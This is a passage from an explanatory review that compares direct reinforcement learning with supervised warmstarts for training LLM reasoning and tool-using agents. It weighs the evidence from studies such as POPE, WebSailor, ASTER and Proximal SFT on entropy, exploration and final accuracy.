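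Direct RL did less well with a smaller model. When DeepSeek ran it on Qwen2.5-32B-Base, the model reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, whereas SFT on responses from DeepSeek-R1 took the same model to 72.6%. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a reconstruction of how DeepSeek's project developed, notes that DeepSeek drew a general lesson in favour of distilling larger models into smaller ones. But size can't be the whole explanation, because in the results collected by *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B reached 56.4% by direct RL, about the same as a Qwen model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (55.5%). MiMo and Qwen had different pretraining, which may matter more than the number of parameters.

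### Supervised training on hard mathematics problems

Qu and colleagues compared direct RL with supervised training on problems where exploration is especially difficult. They started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and kept only mathematics problems that it failed in all 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. Every problem came with a reference solution, such as one written by a person. They trained one supervised baseline on the full solutions and the other on a short opening section (a prefix) of each solution, followed by a correct completion that the model had written.

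| Training on the hard problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 77.3% |
| Direct RL | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 81.4% |
| SFT on full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% | 64.1% |
| SFT on prefix and own completion | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% | 77.6% |
| POPE (solutions as hints) | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 82.6% |

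The hard set consists of the training problems, so its columns measure how many of those problems the model learned to solve. On AIME 2025, a separate test, direct RL improved single-attempt accuracy by only 1.5 points.

The starting model scores above zero on problems that it had always failed, because 128 failures do not prove that success is impossible. If the model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, it has about an even chance of failing all 128 attempts. These rare successes gave direct RL a little to learn from. At an average success rate of 0.57%, fewer than 5% of groups of eight rollouts would contain a correct answer at the start.

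The comparison is fair only if the supervised models also had RL, and the paper is unclear about whether they did. It describes the baselines as SFT "followed by standard RL", and Appendix C, on why SFT and then RL fails on hard problems, also refers to the poor results in this table. But the discussion of the results presents RL after the SFT warmstart as a further test, which would be odd if the table already included it. The figures more likely come from after RL, because the description of the baselines is explicit. If they come from before RL, they show only that SFT was a poor substitute for RL on these problems, and all the evidence about warmstarts is in Appendix C.

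That appendix tracks RL starting from the model trained on prefixes and its own completions. Token entropy collapses and stays low, and the model can solve a smaller share of hard problems than POPE throughout. Qu and colleagues explain that correct responses to hard problems are rare under the model's distribution, so a model with low entropy keeps sampling near-copies of the same opening and seldom reaches them. However, their curves compare the warmstarted model with POPE, which had hints during RL, and not with direct RL. They write that the warmstart brought virtually no gain in solvability over direct RL, but the table suggests it did harm, if the figures there come from after RL.

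The AIME scores suggest that lost variety is only part of the explanation. SFT on full solutions lowered pass@1 by 14 points and pass@16 by 13, as one would expect if the model had learned a worse way of reasoning. The model trained on prefixes and its own completions lost 10 points on pass@1 but none on pass@16, almost the reverse of what narrowing alone would produce. Qu and colleagues say that the written solutions follow a different style of reasoning from the model's, and that copying them disrupts the model's own reasoning.

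A lighter warmstart might not have worked better. The SFT ran for three epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001, the same settings as the lightest run in the TARS ablation, although the models and data differed. Qu and colleagues also report that when they stopped SFT early to avoid memorisation, the model had high entropy but could not reliably write in either its original style or that of the solutions, and RL could not make good use of it. This directly challenges the case for a light warmstart, because it suggests that there may be no good stopping point between too little imitation and too much. But they give no scores for the early-stopped model, so the evidence for this claim is weaker than for their other results.

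### Using the same solutions as hints

POPE stands for Privileged On-Policy Exploration. It gives the model part of a solution to read but never trains the model to reproduce it.

1. For each hard problem, try prefixes of the written solution at evenly spaced lengths. Keep the shortest one from which the starting model reaches the correct answer at least once. If none works, use a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution.
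2. Put the prefix in the prompt, with an instruction to study it and continue from where it stops.
3. Run GRPO on an equal mix of the original problems and the versions with hints, updating the model only on the text it writes itself.
4. Test the model without hints.

With a hint, some rollouts succeed, which gives GRPO a signal. The model learns how to finish the problem from a promising point. To solve the problem unaided, it then only has to reach a similar point. Qu and colleagues argue that long reasoning makes this easier because the model often backtracks and restates earlier steps, so it practises from points it could also reach without the hint.

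They tested this explanation by telling the model not to restate or refer to anything in the hint. The model then solved more problems with hints, but its pass@32 without hints fell. This is good evidence that restating or referring to the hint helps the skill carry over to the original problem.

POPE beat direct RL on every measure in the table, and the gap grew when 1,000 easier problems were added to the 256 hard ones. Direct RL's pass@1 on the hard set fell to 2.2%, compared with 14.0% for POPE. Qu and colleagues attribute the fall to interference, in which RL mainly improves performance on problems the model already solves sometimes and makes little progress on the rest. The drop is about as large as the gap between direct RL and the model trained on full solutions. A poor choice of prompts can therefore undermine exploration even without a warmstart.

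### One model trained from scratch

Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been through extensive post-training. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) avoided this complication in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, by training their own 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics. They saved checkpoints during pretraining and trained each in three ways: direct RL, SFT, and SFT followed by RL on the same questions.

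In the main SFT condition, the model trained on one worked solution per question, while RL used only the final answers. On GSM8K, direct RL raised pass@1 from about 2% to 18% at a checkpoint pretrained on only 4 billion tokens. From 10 billion tokens onwards, direct RL matched SFT followed by RL on both pass@1 and pass@32, without any worked solutions after pretraining.

The two routes reached that level differently. Direct RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32. With a warmstart, SFT raised pass@32 considerably, and RL then raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that SFT, rather than RL itself, constrains exploration.

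The results don't fully support that conclusion. SFT had already raised pass@32 before RL reversed a little of that gain, and the final models performed about equally. Bansal and colleagues suggest more simply that pass@32 dropped because the model had already seen solutions to the same questions during SFT and had less left to discover. If that is right, the order of the stages determines which one the gain is attributed to, and the warmstart need not have prevented RL from finding anything it would otherwise have found.

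The number of solutions per question also mattered. The dataset averaged 23, and SFT alone on all of them beat direct RL on pass@8 and pass@32. Adding RL to that model gave the best pass@1. Training on varied solutions from other sources can thus help a model solve more problems over several attempts than training on its own, which is evidence against the claim that imitation always narrows a model's outputs.

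On the harder MATH problems, direct RL scored lower than SFT followed by RL throughout pretraining. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same data scored higher overall but gained no more from RL than the smaller model did. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining narrowed the gap between the two methods. Direct RL seems to need a model that already has some of the relevant skill, whether or not it has seen questions in chat form.

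The clearest advantage of direct RL in this study was outside mathematics. SFT lowered the model's scores on six general benchmarks by an average of 4 to 8 percentage points, whichever set of solutions it used, while direct RL left them essentially unchanged. However, Bansal and colleagues ran SFT for five epochs, until performance levelled off, so their results don't show how much of this damage a lighter warmstart would do.

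They also tried running RL and SFT at the same time, computing an update from each at every step and applying the average. The resulting model had the highest pass@32 of any recipe that used one solution per question, and it kept its general ability, but its pass@1 was lower than after direct RL or SFT alone. This fits with POPE in that the worked solutions helped when they accompanied the model's own exploration.

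### Tool use and long tasks

Unlike models that only write text, agents must call tools in a valid format and respond to the results. *E3-TIR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared direct RL with SFT followed by RL for models that could run code and search for information. All of the starting models were instruction-tuned.

| Starting model and test | Direct RL | SFT, then RL | E3-TIR |
|---|---|---|---|
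| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ten benchmarks | 43.2 | 44.2 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ten benchmarks | 49.0 | 49.9 | 52.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, ten benchmarks | 44.9 | 45.7 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ALFWorld | 86.5 | 81.5 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, SciWorld | 63.5 | 65.0 | 67.5 |

The warmstart raised scores by about one point on the ten benchmarks of mathematics and factual questions. On ALFWorld, where the agent acts in a simulated household for up to 30 turns, direct RL scored five points higher. Guo, Shi and colleagues suggest that SFT was especially harmful there because an agent trained to copy expert trajectories is poorly prepared for situations its own actions lead to. But the warmstart scored slightly higher on SciWorld, which also takes many turns, so the explanation does not hold for long tasks in general.

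Direct RL and SFT followed by RL had different faults even where their scores were close. Under direct RL, the 3-billion-parameter model needed a lot of trial and error to write valid code and came to rely on tools at the expense of reasoning. After training, it made 2.52 tool calls per question, of which 7.4% were invalid, compared with 1.82 calls and 3.8% after SFT and RL. In the warmstarted models, entropy collapsed later in training, and further RL brought little improvement.

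E3-TIR, the researchers' own method, begins with a small amount of training on the model's own outputs, then uses expert trajectories during an early phase of RL. It samples several continuations from the points in a trajectory where the model's predictions of what comes next are least certain, alongside rollouts the model generates from scratch. It drops the expert material for a problem once the model's own best rollout earns at least as high a reward. In their tests, the best mix started eight of 16 rollouts from expert material.

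Guo, Shi and colleagues found that rollouts branching from expert prefixes had higher entropy and more varied rewards than rollouts the model began by itself. This challenges an assumption behind the case for direct RL, that the model's own attempts are more varied. However, the prefixes were used as starting points for sampling, and the result does not carry over to SFT on whole trajectories. When the researchers replaced their objective with a weighted mixture of ordinary SFT and RL, performance collapsed.

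### Where direct RL stalls

Direct RL cannot learn from a prompt on which every rollout fails, and this is the main argument for a warmstart on hard tasks. Setlur and Kumar, who also worked on POPE, report that RL with a reward only for the final answer rarely taught a model to solve problems it had never solved in many attempts. Rewarding progress along the way worked better. Like POPE, this approach provides a learning signal during RL instead of changing the starting model.

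Sampling more rollouts is a less reliable remedy. Bansal and colleagues compared groups of five rollouts with groups of 64, on easy and hard sets of training questions, and found similar final accuracy. The model learned more from each question with the larger groups, but training used far more computation.

A stalled run can also be hard to recognise from its training reward. At checkpoints that had seen between 4 and 10 billion tokens, direct RL worked with some random seeds and failed with others, and Bansal and colleagues report the successful ones. They also show two runs from the same checkpoint with nearly identical training rewards. One improved a lot on GSM8K. The other barely improved on pass@1 and got worse on pass@32, and its reward on held-out questions rose only to the 10% that the model could earn for correct formatting.

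For agents, a poor starting point can harm the whole RL run, as the WebSailor comparison suggested. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) applied the same RL recipe to different starting checkpoints on three agent benchmarks. The worst starting point trained unstably and finished last on every task, which the researchers take as proof that RL needs a strong initialisation. Models that had first learned from the results of their own actions, or from reflecting on them, usually ended RL ahead of those that had imitated experts, and the gap never reversed. A preparatory stage can therefore help exploration without relying mainly on imitation.

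### Why POPE and TARS give different advice

POPE and TARS share an author, Aviral Kumar, yet TARS recommends a warmstart and POPE advises against one. The difference makes sense given what each starting model lacked. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could already earn the safety reward by refusing, and TARS used SFT to get it to reason first. Qwen3-4B-Instruct already reasoned at length and followed instructions well. It lacked correct answers to particular problems, and a prefix in the prompt was enough for it to reach some of them. POPE depends on the model's existing reasoning and instruction-following skills, so its success is not a reason to skip SFT for a model that lacks them.

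The examples differed, as did the models. TARS trained on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning, while POPE's baseline trained on written solutions that left out most of the reasoning. *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, an earlier account of the method, says that such concise solutions, though correct, make "poor fine-tuning targets". The data could therefore explain why SFT on full solutions did poorly. The other baseline also did worse than direct RL, even though most of the reasoning in its examples came from the model itself, which partly answers this objection. However, each of those examples began with part of someone else's solution, which the model had to learn to produce unprompted.

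The two studies do not contradict each other, because neither fully tested the other's recommendation. TARS did not test direct RL, and POPE did not test a warmstart on long reasoning traces written by a stronger model. A test on POPE's hard problems could use several such traces for each problem, stop SFT at different points, and run the same RL from every checkpoint and from the original model. If direct RL still won, the problem would be the supervised stage itself and not just the solutions available to Qu and colleagues.

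## The case for a fuller warmstart on well-chosen data

POPE's starting model needed only a hint in the prompt, but other tasks require behaviour that a model almost never produces unprompted, such as searching the web a dozen times before answering. Researchers who favour a fuller warmstart argue that SFT widens exploration on these tasks because the model then samples responses it would otherwise rarely produce during RL. They also consider the content of the examples more important than how early SFT stops.

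If a useful behaviour appears in one rollout in 10,000, direct RL with groups of eight rollouts samples it about once every 1,250 prompts. If SFT raises the rate to one in ten, 57% of groups contain it at least once.

Cen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior Injection*, give a second reason for preparing the model. They derive how one small GRPO update on a single prompt changes performance on other prompts. The change is proportional to

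√(α(1 − α)) × (K₊ − K₋)

where α is the fraction of the prompt's rollouts that are correct. K₊ is how much raising the probability of a correct rollout improves the model's answers elsewhere, and K₋ is the same quantity for an incorrect rollout. The square root is zero when all the rollouts fail or all succeed, 0.33 when one in eight is correct, and 0.5 when half are. The bracket means that two models with the same success rate can learn different amounts from the same prompt, depending on how well their correct reasoning carries over to other problems.

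To improve both factors, Cen and colleagues insert short passages into the worked solutions used for SFT. Some passages start a calculation too early, state that the inputs are missing, and go back. Others gather the relevant facts before a step or split a calculation into parts. They used 2,000 such examples, whereas the rival methods, which shuffled the order of the premises or the solution steps, used 8,000. They report that the added behaviours significantly increased the gain from RL on two sets of synthetic reasoning problems. Because those problems have a known structure, a program can insert each behaviour where it belongs. For most other tasks, a developer has to find or generate examples that already contain the behaviour.

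### What DeepSeek-R1's supervised stage added

DeepSeek wanted DeepSeek-R1's output to be easier to read than R1-Zero's, so it started from the same pretrained model but first fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples of long reasoning in a readable, conversational style. Guo, Yang and colleagues report that this stage greatly improved instruction following but lowered accuracy on AIME problems, and that the next round of RL recovered most of the lost accuracy.

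DeepSeek then sampled new reasoning examples from the RL-trained model and kept the correct ones. It added examples of writing and other general tasks, fine-tuned the pretrained model again on about 800,000 examples in total, and finished with another round of RL. R1's large lead over R1-Zero on instruction following therefore comes from several stages, and the final scores don't show how much the first stage contributed.

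The supervised data added a style and some general skills that R1-Zero was never rewarded for. The two models' similar AIME scores show that a large supervised stage need not make the final model worse at mathematics, but they are not evidence that SFT helped RL find better mathematical reasoning.

### Web search with rare rewards

Agents are a harder test because they must get many steps right before receiving any reward. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* says their warmstart is usually meant to teach correct tool calls, the order of steps, and how to move between reasoning, tool use and answering.

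Li, Zhang and Yin (2025), in *WebSailor*, wrote questions that hide the obvious search terms, for instance by replacing an exact date with a vague period. OpenAI's o3 model needed up to 40 tool calls for some of them. The warmstart used just over 2,000 solutions generated by existing reasoning models, each with a correct final answer and more than five tool calls.

Direct RL on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct produced a larger gain than RL from this warmstart, but the warmstarted agent still finished well ahead. Its lead was much wider on BrowseComp-en, an especially difficult set of web questions. The warmstarted agent made many tool calls throughout RL, while the direct-RL agent's count rose steadily but stayed far lower.

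RL in this project ran for only 50 steps, because long searches make each step slow. The direct-RL agent was still increasing its tool use, so it might have closed some of the gap with more training. The comparison is good evidence that a small warmstart can save a lot of RL training time, but weaker evidence for the researchers' claim that agents on such tasks need one.

Li and colleagues also replaced the expert models' reasoning at each step with a brief justification written by another model. They kept the experts' actions and the results. They expected the wordy, distinctive style of the original reasoning to keep the agent from developing its own strategies, and dozens of long passages would have overflowed the context window. The warmstart therefore taught the agent the experts' way of searching but not their writing style. Li and colleagues did not compare it with a warmstart on the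 original reasoning, so the effect of the rewriting on exploration is unknown.

### A warmstart that kept entropy high

In *ASTER* (2026), Zhang, He and colleagues found a similar benefit in mathematics and also tracked entropy. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a model already tuned for long reasoning, to solve competition problems using Python code. Under direct RL, the model made little use of the code tool. When they rewarded correct answers only if the model had run some code, tool use rose at first, but the model often went back to reasoning in text, with a quick code check at the end.

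Two of the three warmstarts used published datasets in which most solutions contain only one or two tool calls, and neither did better than direct RL. The third used 45,000 solutions generated by GPT-OSS-20B, many of them with long chains of tool calls. The model trained on these solutions reached the best final accuracy and had the highest token entropy throughout RL. Entropy fell faster under direct RL.

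Zhang and colleagues then split the 45,000 solutions by how often each used the tool and ran the same RL after a warmstart on each part.

| Solutions used for the warmstart | Number | Approximate SFT updates | Rank after RL on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 9 tool calls | 4,000 | 190 | 1 |
| All | 45,000 | 2,100 | 2 |
| At most 5 tool calls | 37,000 | 1,700 | 3 |
| At most 1 tool call | 22,000 | 1,000 | 4 |

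The update counts are based on six passes through the data in batches of 128. The amount of training alone cannot explain how the four warmstarts ranked. The best one used the fewest updates, which advocates of light warmstarts could cite, but among the other three, more updates went with better results. The share of solutions with many tool calls is consistent with the ranking of all four.

The SFT warmstart lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 72.7% to 54.6%, but RL then raised it to 85.0%. A developer who chose a warmstart by its accuracy before RL would have rejected this one.

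### Why supervised training can raise entropy

The entropy result seems to conflict with the argument that SFT makes a model overconfident. The conflict disappears if we write the supervised loss, averaged over the distribution q from which the examples come, as

average loss = H(q) + KL(q ‖ π)

H(q) is the entropy of the examples. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution π is from q. Training cannot change H(q), so it can only bring the model closer to the examples. That lowers the model's entropy if the examples are more predictable than the model's own output, and raises it if they are less predictable.

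Suppose a model opens its solutions with algebra 95% of the time and with code 5% of the time, so the entropy of that choice is 0.20 nats. SFT on examples split evenly between the two moves the entropy towards 0.69 nats. If training continues until the model has memorised which opening goes with which problem, entropy on those problems falls towards zero. The claim that SFT lowers entropy therefore applies to long training on few examples, or to examples narrower than the model's existing habits. An already heavily trained model may have quite narrow habits.

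Higher average entropy does not always mean more exploration, though. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* describes ARPO, a method that starts extra rollouts where entropy jumps after a tool returns its output. If such jumps are common, a model that calls tools more often will have higher average entropy even when it is no less certain in any given situation. The ASTER comparison cannot separate this effect from a wider search for solutions.

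### Three ways to make a warmstart heavier

The TARS ablation kept the examples fixed and changed how far training moved the model, whereas most of the differences in ASTER came from changing the examples. A warmstart can be heavier because it takes more update steps, uses more distinct examples, or uses examples that are further from how the model already writes. These changes may not affect exploration in the same way. Repeating the same examples pushes the model towards reproducing them, while adding new ones makes it less likely to favour any one. Unfamiliar examples require a larger change to the model, even if the number of steps stays the same.

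### Examples far from the model's own style

In *Plan Before Search*, Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to break a question into ordered sub-questions before searching Wikipedia. Direct RL failed differently depending on the model. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's entropy started at about 0.06 and stayed there, and the model produced plans in the right format but didn't use them in its reasoning. Qwen3-4B-Base trained normally for about 50 steps, then its entropy rose past 2.5, its output lost the required format, and the reward disappeared.

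Qwen2.5-3B-Base learned to plan through RL, provided that an earlier round of RL had taught it to summarise what it found. The researchers used it to write 4,500 planning examples for all the other models, and trained each model on these examples for three epochs before RL. Across eight runs, entropy at the start of RL was between 0.12 and 0.28. This was higher than the level at which the 3-billion-parameter Instruct model had been stuck, but lower than Qwen2.5-3B-Base's 0.5.

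They then replaced the small model's examples with 4,500 from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The scores below are average exact-match accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks.

| Model trained | Small model's examples | 72B model's examples | RL after the 72B examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base | 43.0% | 41.4% | No collapse reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 46.1% | 45.1% | Collapsed in several runs |
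| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.3% | 43.8% | Collapsed in several runs |

For the two models that collapsed, the 72B scores come from the best checkpoint before the collapse. Qian and colleagues conclude that the smaller models could not reliably reproduce the larger model's reasoning, so SFT gave them a poor starting point for RL. On this view, a weaker teacher can be better if the student could plausibly have written the same examples.

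However, the two models that collapsed after the 72B warmstart also collapsed under direct RL. The larger model's examples may have failed to fix an existing instability rather than caused one. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the 72B warmstart still reached 45.1%, compared with 40.5% for direct RL at its best.

Besides its style, the small teacher had the advantage of RL training on the planning reward that the students would later face, so its examples showed behaviour that earned this reward. A fairer test would give the 72B model the same RL before collecting its examples, or measure how probable each set of examples was under the student. The experiment shows that the source of the examples can matter even when their number and the training settings are the same, but it does not establish that distance from the student's own style is the reason.

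### More distinct examples

A developer can add new problems to the warmstart data or add more solutions to the same problems. In *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues tested varied solutions to a fixed set of problems. They converted each solution into a formal expression, rewrote the expression with rules such as a(b + c) = ab + ac, checked the result with a solver, and had a language model turn it back into prose. The new solutions reached the same answer by different steps, whereas paraphrases mostly changed the wording.

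They fine-tuned three models on these solutions and, after GRPO, compared them with models trained on the original solutions, on paraphrases, or on correct solutions sampled from a fine-tuned model. The varied solutions gave the best final accuracy in all six combinations of model and benchmark, but the leads over the next-best method ranged from 0.08 to 2.66 percentage points, and four of the six were below half a point. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 test questions, 0.08 points is about one question.

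The paper also reports two accuracies for what appears to be the same setting. Qwen2.5-1.5B trained with up to five solutions per GSM8K problem scores 76.95% in the main comparison and 75.06% in a test of how many solutions to use. That 1.89-point difference is larger than five of the six leads. In the second test, ten or twenty solutions per problem did no better than five. The results are consistent with a small benefit from varied reasoning, but much of the apparent advantage could be noise. *OPD Before RL* found no benefit from a more varied set of teacher responses.

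Larger changes in the dataset had clearer effects. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven datasets of math and code problems with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The datasets ranged from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples. Accuracy before RL rose with each change they tried. They estimate from a regression on the seven datasets that adding problems helped nearly twice as much as a similar proportional increase in solutions per problem.

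They then ran the same mathematics RL on two models, one trained on the largest dataset and one on a smaller version of it. The first began 6.6 points ahead on AIME 2024 and finished 1.6 points ahead. More SFT data therefore did not hurt the result after RL, but RL closed most of the gap. The final lead is also modest relative to measurement noise, since random sampling alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. On AIME 2025, by contrast, the model trained on the largest dataset kept a substantial lead over another starting model, DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model.

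RL could still find new solutions after this very large warmstart. The final model, which went through further RL on code, had higher pass@k than its SFT starting point even at k = 128. At k = 128, the gain was still 5 points on one set of coding problems but had shrunk to 1.2 points on AIME 2025. On each of two coding benchmarks, the final model also solved more than ten problems that the SFT model had failed in all 128 attempts.

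A small dataset may be enough to teach a single behaviour. In *Plan Before Search*, increasing the dataset from 1,500 to 4,500 examples raised average accuracy after RL only from 42.3% to 43.0%.

### More passes through the same examples

Qiao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) test longer SFT more directly in *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents*. They trained agents that write code to answer questions about spreadsheets and databases. They varied the number of warmstart epochs on a fixed set of 3,843 examples, then ran RL. The gain from RL shrank with each additional epoch, but models that began RL with higher scores still tended to finish with higher scores.

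A smaller gain from RL can mean that SFT narrowed the model or that it had already taught some of what RL would have taught. The final score is a better guide than the gain, and here it was higher for the stronger start. The test had only 240 questions, so an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about three points, and small differences between epochs mean little.

In a larger comparison on the full training set, the 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 58.0% after direct RL, 62.5% after SFT alone, and 63.4% after SFT followed by RL. Adding the warmstart to RL therefore raised the average by more than five points, while adding RL to SFT raised it by less than one. RL was prone to collapse with or without the warmstart, and Qiao and colleagues had to run many trials and pick a good checkpoint. A third method, which combined SFT and RL after the warmstart, reached 68.1%. It gave SFT 90%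 of the weight at first and later reduced this to 5%. When they kept the SFT weight high throughout, entropy collapsed and the reward eventually fell, so prolonged imitation did narrow these agents' outputs.

Liu, Yang and colleagues found that SFT accuracy in their mathematics and code models kept rising until about the fifth epoch, which they attribute to a helpful degree of overfitting in long reasoning. This supports longer SFT for a model that will not go on to RL. They did not run RL from the successive epochs, so the result does not show whether the later epochs help RL.

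### Setting the sampling temperature

Developers can partly offset a loss of entropy by raising the sampling temperature during RL. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Temperatures below 1 favour the most likely tokens, and temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. If two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 nats at T = 1 but only 0.12 at T = 0.6.

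Liu, Yang and colleagues ran a stage of mathematics RL from the same model at three temperatures. Before this comparison, their SFT model scored 62.0% on AIME 2024 and 48.4% on AIME 2025.

| Temperature during RL | Entropy at the start | Entropy later | AIME 2024 after RL | AIME 2025 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | about 0.15 | stayed below 0.2 | 64.6% | 52.4% |
| 0.85 | about 0.26 | rose to about 0.38 | 67.6% | 56.8% |
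| 1.0 | about 0.4 | fell to about 0.22 | 65.3% | 56.7% |

They recommend a temperature that keeps the temperature-adjusted entropy near 0.3. At a temperature of 0.6, the model explored too little. At 1.0, its outputs were more varied at first, but its rewards were 3–4% lower than at 0.85, and its entropy then fell. The best temperature depends on the model that SFT produces, so the entropy target of 0.3 is a rule of thumb from their trials.

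Raising the sampling temperature flattens the whole distribution, which makes poor continuations more likely along with good ones. It also does little for behaviours to which the model gives almost no probability. Comparisons between warmstarts should still account for temperature, because a heavily fine-tuned model with low entropy may need a higher one than a lightly fine-tuned model. Running RL from both at the same temperature can make the heavier warmstart look worse than it is.

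## The case for changing the supervised objective instead of shortening it

Researchers who raise the sampling temperature are trying to undo the narrowing after SFT has caused it. Others want to prevent it by changing the supervised loss. They object that early stopping limits the narrowing only by limiting what the model learns from the examples. A loss with a different target might teach the new behaviour fully and still leave some probability on other responses.

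Li, Chen and colleagues made this case in 2024, in the paper that the earlier four-token example comes from. Their alternative, GEM, measures the distance between the model and the examples differently and adds a reward for entropy. Later proposals restrict the size of each update, treat some tokens differently from others, or soften the target. On-policy distillation also replaces the text the model trains on.

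### Restricting the size of each update

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, borrow the clipping rule that GRPO uses. For each token y in an example, they compare the current model's probability with that of a slightly older copy:

r = π(y) / π_old(y)

Training then maximises the average of min(r, 1 + ε), with ε set to 0.28 in the main experiments. If the older copy gives a token a probability of 0.20, the loss stops raising that probability once it reaches 0.256 in the current model. Every few steps, the current model replaces the older copy, and the probability can rise again.

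The rule limits how fast the model changes, but not how far it can eventually change. The loss is still lowest when the example's token has probability 1, and seven rounds at the maximum rate would raise a token's probability from 0.20 to 1. Proximal SFT is therefore closer to a light warmstart than it may seem, except that it limits each token separately. Zhu and colleagues found that the rule mostly limited updates on words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which mark the long reasoning style of the examples.

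Two instruction-tuned models were trained on long maths solutions for about ten epochs. Entropy dropped sharply after each epoch of ordinary SFT but changed smoothly under Proximal SFT. RL then started from the checkpoints with the best maths scores.

| Starting model and warmstart | Maths before RL | Maths after RL | General tests after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary SFT | 48.0% | 52.4% | 59.9% |
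| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Proximal SFT | 47.0% | 53.3% | 64.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ordinary SFT | 36.8% | 40.5% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Proximal SFT | 35.9% | 41.8% | 62.0% |

The maths gain after RL is only about one point. The gain on general tests is larger, and about two-thirds of it comes from IFEval, which tests instruction following. On IFEval, the Llama model finished at 31.9% with ordinary SFT and 71.0% with Proximal SFT. These results are better evidence that Proximal SFT protects existing abilities than that it helps RL explore.

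Holding the model close to its starting point limited what it learned. When Zhu and colleagues never refreshed the older copy, the Qwen model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 11.3% to only 13.0%, compared with 19–23% when they refreshed it.

Even with a changed loss, the length of supervised training still mattered. In a separate experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base was fine-tuned on preferred responses and then trained with DPO. The final win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers, was 17.0% after ordinary SFT and 23.3% after Proximal SFT, but only 19.3% after twice as many steps of Proximal SFT. DPO learns from fixed pairs of responses, so this result may not carry over to RL.

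### Choosing which tokens to learn from

Most tokens in a worked solution follow almost automatically from the text before them, while a few decide which way the solution goes. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, propose a method called EKSFT that skips tokens where imitation seems likely to do the most damage. In each batch, it ranks tokens by the entropy of the model's prediction and by the KL divergence between that prediction and the starting model's. It masks the highest-ranked tokens on either list and minimises

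L = CE(unmasked) − λ_H × H(masked) + λ_KL × KL(masked)

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the unmasked tokens. On the masked tokens, the other two terms reward uncertainty and closeness to the starting model, and nothing rewards matching the example. Unlike Proximal SFT, this loss changes what the model converges toward, at least for tokens that stay masked.

The SFT stage used 3,000 solutions, and RL used about 43,000 other problems. On four sets of competition problems, Qwen3-8B averaged 51.1% after EKSFT and RL, compared with 48.3% after ordinary SFT and RL and 46.6% after direct RL. Pass@32 was 78.3%, 72.7% and 70.1% respectively. The three methods ranked in the same order on both measures for Qwen3-4B.

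The improvement seems to depend on combining masking with the entropy and KL terms. With masking alone, pass@32 before RL was lower than after ordinary SFT, at 62.5% against 63.3% for the smaller model and 67.0% against 70.4% for the larger. Applying the entropy and KL terms to every token also did worse than the full method.

*SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) keeps every token in the ordinary loss and adds a penalty of (p − ½)², where p is the probability the model gives to the example's token. The penalty applies only where the model's top few candidates leave a fair amount of probability to other tokens. It is meant to draw p towards one half, but at the weight used in the paper, training still pushes p towards 1, because the slope of the combined loss, −1/p + 2p − 1, is negative for every p below 1. At p = 0.9, the push is about 28% as strong as under the ordinary loss alone.

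After RL, SED-SFT beat ordinary SFT by 1.2 points on one model and 2.1 on another. The gain depended on the share of tokens exempt from the penalty. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, exempting 70% of tokens gave an average of 37.7%, but exempting 50% or 80% gave 35.7%, the same as ordinary SFT.

Researchers also disagree about which tokens a model should learn from. *Light-IF* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) favours tokens to which the model assigns low probability, because these carry what is new in the examples. It scores each token as −log p − 0.8H, where p is the token's probability and H is the entropy of the model's prediction, and trains on the tokens with the highest scores. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) recommends nearly the opposite, arguing that fitting less plausible tokens distorts the model's existing knowledge. One version keeps a token only if it and all less likely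 candidates together hold at least half of the starting model's probability.

Both methods improved results after RL. *Light-IF* trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow instructions with many constraints. The model scored 84.7% on IFEval after direct RL, 84.5% after ordinary SFT then RL, and 88.3% after SFT on only the selected tokens then RL. The direct run had an extra reward for response length, so its comparison with the other two isn't exact.

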